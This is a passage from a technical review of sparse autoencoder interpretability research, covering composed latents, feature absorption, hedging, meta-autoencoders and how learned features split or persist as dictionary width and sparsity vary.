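With $m$ colors and $n$ shapes, there are $m + n$ features but $mn$ pairs. Two colors and two shapes are a special case because $m + n$ and $mn$ are both 4. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three of each, where a small autoencoder might learn the 6 features and a large one the 9 pairs. With ten of each, an autoencoder would need 100 latents to cover every pair but only 20 to cover every feature.

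At intermediate widths, an autoencoder can have a latent for each feature and use the rest for the most common pairs. A latent for red squares reduces the L1 penalty by $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$ on every red square. Surplus latents therefore need not go unused, contrary to what Conjecture's team assumed when they proposed finding the right width by comparing dictionaries.

Composed latents are less useful when feature strengths vary independently. If red fires at strength $a$ and square at strength $b$, a red-square latent alone minimizes the squared error by firing at $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves an error of $(a-b)^2/2$. Adding other composed latents can't remove the error completely, because each contributes color and shape in equal amounts.

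Which dictionary performs better depends on how strongly training enforces sparsity. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If two latents can be active, only the separate dictionary reconstructs every input exactly. If only one can be active, the separate dictionary must leave out the weaker feature and has an average error of 1/6, compared with 1/12 for the composed dictionary. An L1 penalty has a similar effect. The separate dictionary has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is small, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ its average loss is 0.385 at best, while the composed dictionary can reach 0.375 with one active latent per input.

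### Composed latents in a toy network

Demian Till argued in 2024 that the L1 penalty could push autoencoders to learn common combinations of features. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this on a small network in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). Each input contained one of two features $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one of two features $y_1$ and $y_2$, like the colors and shapes above. The network had to compress the strengths of all four features into two numbers and then restore them. It learned to place $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Anders and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the pairs of numbers.

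In the first experiment, the two active features always had equal strength. Five autoencoders trained with the same settings all learned directions that combined features, and only one found any of the true features. Anders and colleagues varied the learning rate and the L1 coefficient over two orders of magnitude, and only one combination of settings produced a mostly correct run.

In the second experiment, the strengths were independent. To the experimenters' surprise, the latents matched the composed pairs even more cleanly than before. Some runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the true features, but other runs with the same settings found composed latents and reached a lower loss.

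They also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. It didn't help, because the four composed directions are just the four true ones rotated by 45 degrees, so they are equally far apart. When the penalty used absolute values, some latents collapsed onto each other and stayed there, because moving apart would have raised the penalty along the way.

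Finally, they made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. More of the best runs then found true features, but others still learned composed ones, and no choice of learning rate and penalty reliably prevented this.

### Was there a right answer to find?

A commenter on the post objected that the activations contain no information about which axes the experimenters chose. Any plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions, and the same activations could have come from a different pair. By this argument, an autoencoder that finds four directions in opposite pairs has succeeded. Another commenter added that the training objective favors the diagonals. If both features fire at strength $A$, the L1 penalty is $2A$ with two separate latents but only $\sqrt{2}A$ with one composed latent.

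We can check the argument by calculating the average L1 penalty for reconstructing the activations exactly. The figures below assume that feature strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the network represents each feature as a vector of length one.

| Data | True directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent strengths, 75% of inputs with one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

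The objection is correct when the strengths are equal. All the activations then lie on the two diagonals, and four diagonal features that fire one at a time would produce the same data. Anders agreed that the true features of this dataset were not the ones he had claimed.

For independent strengths, the objection is only partly right. The activations fill a square with sides parallel to the true axes. The coordinates along those axes are independent, while along the diagonals a large value of one coordinate forces the other to be small. A method that searched for independent coordinates could therefore find the true axes. Sparse training does not search for independence, and both dictionaries need two active latents for almost every point, so the small difference in L1 cost decides in favor of the diagonals. (The second commenter attributed this to the diagonals being the directions of greatest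 variance, but a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction.)

The objection does not explain the last experiment. The true directions incur a lower L1 penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain only one feature, and here 75% did. Unless the penalty was strong enough to spoil the reconstruction, the runs that missed the true features probably got stuck at a worse solution. Till noticed the same problem in the first experiment, where few autoencoders reached the exact diagonals that would have minimized their loss. He suspected that the very small number of dimensions caused this.

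### Absorption

Latents can also combine features when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built synthetic data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each firing at strength 1. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an L1 autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

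The researchers then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 was also active, as "jazz" might fire only when "music" does, while keeping feature 1 active on 5% of inputs. The autoencoder still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly. Latent 0 still pointed along feature 0 but no longer fired when feature 1 was present. Latent 1 fired exactly when feature 1 was active but pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1. The researchers call this absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general feature.

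To see why sparsity rewards absorption, let $\delta$ be the amount of $d_0$ that latent 1 has absorbed. When both features are active, the activation is

$$d_0 + d_1 = (1 - \delta)\, d_0 + 1 \cdot (d_1 + \delta\, d_0).$$

The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A ReLU encoder can produce these strengths by taking the dot product of the input with $d_0 - \delta d_1$ for latent 0 and with $d_1$ for latent 1. The two strengths sum to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where latent 0 switches off. When feature 0 fires alone, the penalty is 1 for any $\delta$.

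This is the proof that Chanin and colleagues give, but it lets the decoder direction $d_1 + \delta d_0$ grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, latent 1 has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ and the cost is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which still falls as $\delta$ rises, from 2 to 1.41. This is the same saving as for a red square. Averaged over all inputs in the toy model, the cost of features 0 and 1 falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

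This is the same ambiguity between music and jazz as in the previous section, but with the opposite sign. The jazz latent gains some of the music direction instead of losing it, so the music latent can stay inactive.

In the toy model, latent 0 has a cosine of 1 with feature 0 but fails to fire a fifth of the times that feature 0 does. Latent 1 fires whenever feature 1 does, but their cosine is only 0.71. Matching strictly by direction would exclude latent 1, and matching strictly by firings would exclude latent 0, so either method would give a count of three recovered features out of four.

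Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, latent 0 fired at 0.22 if both features had strength 1, and not at all if feature 0 dropped to 0.75. The absorbing latent contains the two features in a fixed ratio, so latent 0 has to correct for differences from that ratio. Partial absorption also occurred when feature 1 fired without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder with 12 planted features and $k = 2$. The limit on active latents may be part of the cause. Their listed firing rates add up to an average of 2.14 active features per input, slightly more than the average of 2 latents the autoencoder was allowed. With a high enough $k$, the true dictionary would have reconstructed the data perfectly, and absorption would have brought no advantage.

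In the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to respond to words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent normally would, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

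If the rest of this latent's direction were correct, its cosine with a true "short" feature would still be 0.99. The general latent's direction would also match its feature well, and its missing firings would show up only in a comparison of when latents and features fire. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

### Hedging

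A dictionary with feature absorption can still reconstruct its inputs fully. In hedging, the autoencoder lacks the resources to do so, and mixing features reduces the remaining error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described hedging in an earlier paper, written with Tomáš Dulka, about dictionaries that are too narrow.

For example, suppose music is present in 25% of inputs and jazz in 5%, always together with music, but only one latent is available for both. For simplicity, let it fire at strength 1 whenever music is present and contribute $d_{\text{music}} + \epsilon\, d_{\text{jazz}}$. Its average squared error is

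$$0.20\,\epsilon^2 + 0.05\,(1-\epsilon)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\epsilon = 0.2$. The music latent thus includes a fifth of the jazz direction because a fifth of its inputs are about jazz. In absorption, by contrast, the specific latent takes on the direction of the general feature.

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect, even if the dictionary is wide enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five known features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at a time. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the others, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0. When the correlation was negative, the component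 was negative too. Similarly, a real latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely appear together.

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the planted directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with mixed latents. Similarly, for the colors and shapes of varying strength, the correct dictionary has twice the error of the composed one when only one latent can be active.

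Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring those with lower error. If the L0 is too low, they would reject a perfect dictionary. Training optimizes sparsity and reconstruction too, so further training cannot be expected to correct the mistake.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the true features. They project each input in a batch onto every decoder direction, sort the results, and take the value at a fixed rank well beyond the plausible L0. If latents match features, most latents are unrelated to any given input, so this value should be close to zero. Mixed latents have larger projections on inputs that contain any of their components. In the 50-feature experiment, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

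On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the value rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near an L0 of 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their latents may well combine features. The evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

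### Decomposing the latents themselves

Leask and colleagues looked for composed latents in a real network by training a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of the first. If many latents combine parts from a smaller set, the meta-autoencoder should be able to find those parts.

They began with an autoencoder of 49,152 latents trained on GPT-2 small. The meta-autoencoder had to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions from a dictionary of only 2,304 meta-latents, using about four at a time. One of the original latents fired on references to Albert Einstein. An earlier post by some of the same researchers, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), lists its parts and their strengths:

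| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

According to the post, this happens for much the same reason as absorption. Einstein was always a scientist and always German, so the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to contribute the scientist and German directions itself.

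Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions were meaningful in general by giving a language model written descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick the right latent from five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The parts, called meta-latents, also resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders. When they replaced each meta-latent with the most similar latent from a smaller autoencoder and retrained just the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

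But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In the example of colors and shapes, a meta-autoencoder with the four planted directions would explain all of the variance. The remaining 45% might be due to imperfect training or too few meta-latents, or the original latents might contain something that their parts do not.

### Penalizing decomposable latents

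Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two autoencoders together and penalizes the main one for latents that the meta-autoencoder can easily rebuild. If $\hat{w}_i$ is the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of decoder direction $w_i$, the penalty for that latent is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - \hat{w}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and approaches 0 as the reconstruction gets worse, with $\sigma$ setting how quickly. The main autoencoder's loss includes the average penalty multiplied by a coefficient. Training alternates between the two autoencoders, so the meta-autoencoder keeps adapting to the changed directions.

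On GPT-2 large, Levinson compared the best of nine settings with an ordinary autoencoder of the same size and L0. The average absolute correlation between the firings of two latents fell by 7.5%. He also used a test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given a description of a latent and has to tell real examples of its firing from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After he matched the two autoencoders' latents one-to-one, the new latent scored higher in 51.6% of pairs, so the typical latent barely improved.

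These gains came with a 9.3% higher reconstruction error. Replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's output raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary autoencoder. The strongest penalty increased both the correlations and the error. Levinson suggests that it forced directions apart even where they shared real structure. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting improved the fuzzing score by 8.6%, though he calls this result only directional because the autoencoders had not fully converged.

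Levinson did not test the method on planted features, and his other evidence doesn't show whether it separates composed latents. His main measure cannot distinguish a dictionary of individual colors and shapes from a dictionary of their combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, red and blue have a correlation of −1 in the first dictionary, as do square and circle, and the other four pairs of latents have a correlation of 0. In the second dictionary, every pair has a correlation of −1/3. The average absolute correlation is 1/3 in both cases.

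His examples also concern a different kind of mixing, in which one latent covers two senses of a word. An ordinary latent for "too" fired on both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training gave each sense its own latent. It also split a latent for "cookies" into one for baked cookies and one for browser cookies. These two senses rarely occur together, whereas a composed latent joins features because they often occur together.

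### Is a decomposable latent wrong?

In Anders and colleagues' plane, $y_2$ points opposite to $y_1$. Writing $w_{11}$ and $w_{12}$ for the composed directions that join $x_1$ with $y_1$ and with $y_2$, we get

$$w_{11} = \frac{x_1 + y_1}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 = \frac{w_{11} + w_{12}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each direction in either set, composed or true, is a sum of two directions from the other set, with the same weights. A meta-autoencoder given the composed directions would therefore decompose the true features. So a decomposition shows that a second description exists, but not which of the two is correct.

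The symmetry disappears in larger examples. With ten colors and ten shapes, the 20 separate directions can be combined to build all 100 composed ones. If the planted directions are perpendicular, the composed directions can't be combined to build the separate ones, because each contains equal amounts of color and shape, and no sum of them gives pure red. The separate features therefore describe the whole dictionary with fewer directions, although composed latents still describe each input more sparsely. A meta-autoencoder that rebuilt nearly all of a large dictionary from a few parts would be good evidence of composed latents. Leask and colleagues' meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance, which is weaker evidence.

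It also matters whether the network has a separate feature for the combination. A red-square latent consists entirely of red and square. The Einstein latent could represent a real Einstein feature that has absorbed parts of "scientist" and "German". If it does, the latent can still be decomposed, but splitting it into its parts would lose the Einstein feature. The earlier post on meta-autoencoders allows for this. It does not claim to have found the true atoms of the network's computation, and it suggests that Einstein may sometimes be a more useful unit than its parts, just as molecules are more useful than atoms for some purposes.

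Interventions can provide evidence that a network uses the parts of a latent separately, which a decomposition alone cannot show. If it does, changing one part should change only the behavior that depends on that part. In the same authors' informal study of three cities, a combination of meta-latents made GPT-2 associate Tokyo with the French language and the euro but still place it in Japan. The experiment with "short" is stronger evidence. Removing a single direction from the latent eliminated its effect on naming the first letter, so the model was using that part of the latent for a separate purpose.

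## What happens to matches when the dictionary grows?

A latent that matches a feature well at one dictionary width may have no counterpart at another. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several widths on the same layer of a small language model. The narrowest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary widens.

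The researchers could easily tell two of the three base64 latents apart because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text. Splitting can therefore reveal a distinction nobody had thought to look for, but it also makes the count of recovered features depend on the dictionary's size. The dictionary of 4,096 has two latents too many if the answer key lists base64 as one feature, and the dictionary of 512 has two too few if the key lists three.

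### Merged features or compounds?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited width would find an idealized set of features. On their account, many of these features form clusters with similar directions, and a narrow dictionary merges each cluster into a single, more general latent. The most specific latents would then be the true features. Demian Till argued in 2024 that the true features are instead fewer and more general, and that a wide dictionary uses its extra latents for combinations of them, such as red squares.

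Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Both predict that sibling latents, the ones that replace the same general latent, point in similar directions, and under both, siblings can have different effects on the model's output. In Bricken and colleagues' model, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into versions for different subjects, and the machine-learning version made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next. Either a true feature for "the" in machine-learning text or a compound of "the" and "machine learning" would have that effect.

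The accounts differ over what happens at still greater widths. If narrow dictionaries merge features, widening should produce finer latents until every true feature has its own, and the general latents should not return. If wide dictionaries instead combine features into compound latents, the same few features should appear in many latents, and a new latent may derive from two general ones. General latents should also reappear alongside the specific ones once the dictionary has enough latents and enough of them can be active at once.

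Bricken and colleagues found that latents merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the pattern is "more complex than a tree". This is only weak evidence for compounds, because groupings made at different widths need not nest even if they are only mergers.

### One dictionary, three answer keys

Take four latents with the directions

$$w_i = 0.8\,p + 0.6\,q_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 4,$$

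where $p$ is a parent direction that all four share and each $q_i$ is private to one of them. All five directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each $w_i$ then also has length one, and any two of the latents have a cosine of 0.64.

Suppose each input is one of the four $w_i$, and all four are equally common. A dictionary of width four can learn these directions exactly. A dictionary of width one does best with their average direction, which has a cosine of 0.94 with $p$ and 0.85 with each $w_i$. The scores below use one-to-one matching, and the last two columns divide the total by the number of features in the key.

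| Features in the answer key | Total, four latents | Average per feature, four latents | Average per feature, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent only | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| The parent and four private directions | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| The four compounds | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

If the key contains only the parent, the best cosine is 0.8 and three of the four latents are surplus. If it contains the parent and the private directions, the best matching pairs one latent with $p$ and the other three with their own $q_i$, for a total of $0.8 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.6$, which averages 0.65 over the four pairs or 0.52 over the five features. If it contains the four compounds, the same four latents score perfectly. Whether widening the dictionary from one latent to four counts as progress also depends on the key, since the score falls if the key contains only the parent and rises otherwise.

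Nobody could tell from these inputs whether the true features are the five separate directions or the four compounds, just as with colors and shapes that always fire at equal strength.

### Splitting with nothing finer to find

A dictionary may also split features when the data contain neither finer features nor frequent combinations. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution whose features have no finer level, yet 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower combined error and sparsity penalty on it than the best dictionary of two latents.

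A larger dictionary can have a lower L1 penalty than the true one. Suppose two perpendicular features fire on every input, with independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true dictionary reconstructs every input with an average L1 penalty of 1. If it is replaced with 1,000 latents spread over the quarter plane between the two features, some latent points in almost exactly the same direction as each input. One active latent is then enough to reconstruct the input, and the average penalty falls to 0.77.

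*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this is a general property of the L1 objective. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every ray of data (a direction in which some input lies) gets its own latent. This follows from the triangle inequality. If latents with unit directions and non-negative strengths add up to an activation $x$, their strengths must sum to at least $\lVert x \rVert$, with equality only if every active latent points along $x$.

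He also proves that at an optimum, the inputs that activate one latent are never a subset of those that activate another. For example, a jazz latent cannot coexist with a music latent that fires on every jazz input, because absorption would lower the L1 penalty. So if a general latent disappears under an L1 penalty, that is not evidence that the network lacks the general feature.

Dorrell's results apply to perfectly optimized dictionaries, and a trained one may stop splitting features much earlier. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on small networks that had learned three parity tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known bound. The autoencoders ranged from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer. With an L1 coefficient of 0.01, the count of features kept growing as the dictionaries grew. It leveled off at coefficients of 0.1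 and above, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. A plateau shows that the count is stable, but the count could also level off in a dictionary of compounds.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds no such plateau on a language model for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. As the width increased from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew roughly in proportion. The paper also reports a check indicating that this growth came from splitting rather than from discovering rarer features. An alternative method, which decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations, used 6,500 to 7,000 components regardless of how many were available. The flat count suggests that extra capacity does not cause this method to split its components, though it doesn't establish that the components are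 the right ones.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues devised a method, called stitching, to separate new information from finer versions of old information. They added the contribution of a latent from a wide autoencoder to the output of a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already represented much of the same information, and the sum now contains it twice.

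Adding a child latent to a dictionary that already contains its parent can increase the reconstruction error. Suppose the narrow dictionary has a parent latent along $p$, and the input is $w_1 = 0.8\,p + 0.6\,q_1$. The parent fires at 0.8 and leaves a squared error of 0.36. Adding a child latent along $w_1$ at strength 1 doubles the component along $p$ and raises the error to 0.64. Replacing the parent with the child reduces the error to zero.

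Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues split them into two groups by cosine similarity. They called a latent in the wide dictionary a reconstruction latent if its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the narrow dictionary was above a threshold, and a novel latent otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, near the point where adding a latent stopped helping. The GPT-2 dictionaries came in eight widths, from 768 to 98,304 latents, and the two Gemma dictionaries had 16,384 and 32,768.

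The two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries had 768 and 1,536 latents, and 657 of the latents in the wider one were novel. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the narrower dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the narrow autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider one. Adding all the novel latents to the narrow dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The wider autoencoder's error was 18% lower than the narrow one's original error, so the novel latents accounted for about half of the improvement.

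Leask and colleagues needed to swap the reconstruction latents, so they linked every pair of latents with a cosine above the threshold and exchanged each connected group as a whole. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one narrow latent linked to two wide ones. In others, a single wide latent resembled several narrow ones, as a compound would. Swapping almost always reduced the number of active latents. Its effect on the error is less clear, because they report an average improvement at each step in the main text but write in an appendix caption that swaps generally increased the error. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could move in small steps from 768 latents to 12,288.

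They conclude that narrow dictionaries are incomplete and that no single width yields a unique and complete set of features. The first conclusion is well supported. Two dictionaries of the same width were much more alike, with 94% of latents above the 0.7 threshold, so differences between training runs cannot explain all the novel latents. But a lower error shows only that a latent captures something the narrow dictionary missed. That latent could be a compound or part of a fan rather than a true feature.

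The threshold also misses some new information. Each child latent in the example would count as a reconstruction latent because its cosine with its parent is 0.8, even though its private direction is entirely new. The experiments cannot show that every width is incomplete, because they covered two language models and, as Leask and colleagues acknowledge, no very large dictionaries.

### The recovery principle

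Peng and colleagues expect a dictionary with too few latents to still learn the most common true features, and a wider one to keep these and add rarer ones. Like their uniqueness theorem, this recovery principle assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ true features, but unlike the theorem, it allows for reconstruction error.

Order the features from the most common to the rarest, and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ fires. In a dictionary of width $m$, the features beyond the first $m$ have a combined probability of

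$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j.$$

By the theorem, the dictionary recovers both the direction and the firings of feature $i$ whenever $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on the width or the total number of features.

The proof begins with a dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest. Its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$, and the theorem assumes that the learned dictionary comes within a constant factor of the best possible error. If a feature fires much more often than the ignored ones combined, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the inputs that contain it. If strengths also vary freely, the intersecting-subspaces argument used for exact dictionaries holds approximately and isolates that feature.

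The guarantee assumes that no feature always accompanies another, that exactly $K$ features fire on every input, and that the dictionary uses at most $K$ latents at a time. It is also weak. If feature frequencies fall off as one over the square of the rank, the guaranteed number of features grows only as the square root of the dictionary's width $m$, so making the dictionary 32 times wider raises that number less than sixfold.

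A second theorem extends the principle to hierarchies in which a child feature never fires without its parent. Peng and colleagues consider families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child fires whenever the parent does. A wide enough dictionary then contains, for the parent and for each child, a latent that fires in nearly the same places. The theorem does not guarantee anything about the latents' directions, because a child's direction can gain or lose some of the parent's without changing the data.

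Different objectives explain the apparent conflict between this result and Dorrell's proof that a jazz latent cannot coexist with a music latent covering all its inputs. Dorrell's objective includes an L1 penalty, which rewards transferring music into the jazz latent. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents, so a small transfer that leaves both latents active brings no advantage.

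### Do latents persist?

To test the principle, Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million outputs of two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They used nine dictionary widths from 512 to 131,072 and raised $k$, the number of active latents, in steps from 32 to 128.

They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every wider dictionary. For each pair of dictionaries, they found the largest one-to-one matching using only pairs of latents with a cosine of at least 0.7. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted through all five wider dictionaries. The table compares these percentages with those for two other widths and two controls. In one control, the narrower dictionary used $k = 128$ while the wider ones stayed the same. In the other, a second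 training run used the same width and $k$ but a different random starting point.

| Width and original $k$ | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini with $k = 128$ | Nemotron with $k = 128$ | Gemini latents matched in second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, $k = 32$ | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096, $k = 32$ | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768, $k = 64$ | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

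The figure of about 70% is the best result among these three widths. At a width of 32,768, fewer than half the latents persisted, although they had to match only two wider dictionaries. But barely more than half matched a second run of the same width, so much of this loss may come from variation between runs rather than splitting.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 can also count a latent as persistent after it has split. In the example above, the parent latent has a cosine of 0.8 with each of its four children, so a matching would pair it with one of them. Comparing when the latents fire is a stricter test, because a child that fires on a quarter of the parent's inputs has a correlation of about 0.5 with the parent, if both are rare and fire at constant strength. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at width 4,096. A child that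 fires on just over half of the parent's inputs would still count as a match.

Other results fit the principle. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, latents that fired more often were considerably more likely to persist, though this relationship was weaker in the narrowest dictionaries. Across autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most).

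Peng and colleagues also planted features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active at a time, and trained autoencoders that also used eight latents at a time ($k = 8$). Even with a stricter threshold of 0.8, 92% to 99% of latents persisted when judged by their firings, depending on the width and on whether the features formed hierarchies. A much smaller share persisted in the embedding models. The gap could come from the wrong $k$, imperfect training, or real structure that the theory leaves out.

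### Parents that vanish and return

If a wide enough dictionary recovers both parents and children, a general latent lost to splitting should come back at a greater width. Peng and colleagues looked for this in three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each label, they chose the latent that identified it best on half of the data and tested that latent on the other half. On average, both parents and children were easiest to identify at the two greatest widths, 65,536 and 131,072.

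The clearest example is a latent for words beginning with "a". The table shows the share of words in each group that activated this latent at three widths of the Gemini autoencoder.

| Width | $k$ | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents fired on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words in place of the general "a" latent. Their directions included part of the general "a" direction, as estimated from the widest dictionary. At width 131,072, the general latent again fired on nearly all of these words, and specific latents fired on 75% to 87% of the words in their own groups.

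Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents a family of features receives. With one latent for "pet", "dog" and "cat", the dictionary learns mostly "pet" with a little of each animal. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on both animals. With three, it can learn all the features separately. But in their worked example every feature fires at strength 1, so the two compound latents already reconstruct each input exactly with only one active at a time, and a third brings no improvement. A separate "pet" latent returns only if the strengths vary and the dictionary is allowed to use two latents at once.

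In a control experiment, Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries $k = 128$ too, and the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. If so, the parent latent returned in the original series more because $k$ rose than because the dictionary grew wider.

The widest Gemini dictionary also contained 114,762 pairs in which one latent usually fired when a rarer one did, such as "music" and "jazz", or "jazz" and "John Coltrane". These pairs are hard to reconcile with the idea that wide dictionaries contain only the most specific latents. However, a pair counted if the general latent fired on at least about 70% of the specific one's inputs, so some absorption may remain.

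### How far do the findings conflict?

The measurements conflict very little. Leask and colleagues measured how many of the wide dictionary's latents were new, while Peng and colleagues measured how many of the narrow dictionary's latents survived in the wide one. Both numbers can be high: even if all 768 latents of a narrow dictionary survived in one of 1,536, the other 768 latents in the wider dictionary would have no one-to-one counterpart. The recovery principle predicts these new latents, because a narrow dictionary has no room for rarer features.

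Leask and colleagues think that training even wider dictionaries is unlikely to produce a single best set of units, and their meta-autoencoders suggest that many latents in wide dictionaries are compounds. Peng and colleagues expect compounds to separate into stable features in wider dictionaries, as long as $k$ is large enough. The two groups trained their autoencoders under different conditions. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 in the GPT-2 dictionaries while the width grew from 768 to 98,304, but that number quadrupled in the embedding dictionaries. The GPT-2 latents may have kept splitting because so few of them were available to describe each activation. The splitting could also be specific to language-model activations, on which Peng and colleagues have not tested their predictions.

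Someone could separate these possibilities by training dictionaries on the same language-model activations while varying the width and the number of active latents independently, with several runs at each setting and both L1 and TopK objectives. If general latents returned when more latents could be active, even at a fixed width, sparsity would be causing the splitting. If general latents stayed absent at every setting, the case for finer features would be stronger for TopK, but their absence under an L1 penalty would be little evidence, given Dorrell's result.

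The same procedure would need to be tested on planted data, because the return of a parent latent could be an artifact. In the example with four children, one dataset could contain only the compounds, and another could let the parent and private parts vary separately. A dictionary of five latents, with up to two active at once, can reconstruct both datasets exactly using the parent and the four private directions. If training produced a parent latent on both datasets, its return in a real network would not show that the parent is a true feature.

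Researchers would get more direct evidence by applying interventions like the one on the "short" latent to the shared and private directions of sibling latents. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that split latents reported in GPT-2 small have distinct causal roles, and found none.

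## What counts as recovering a circular feature?

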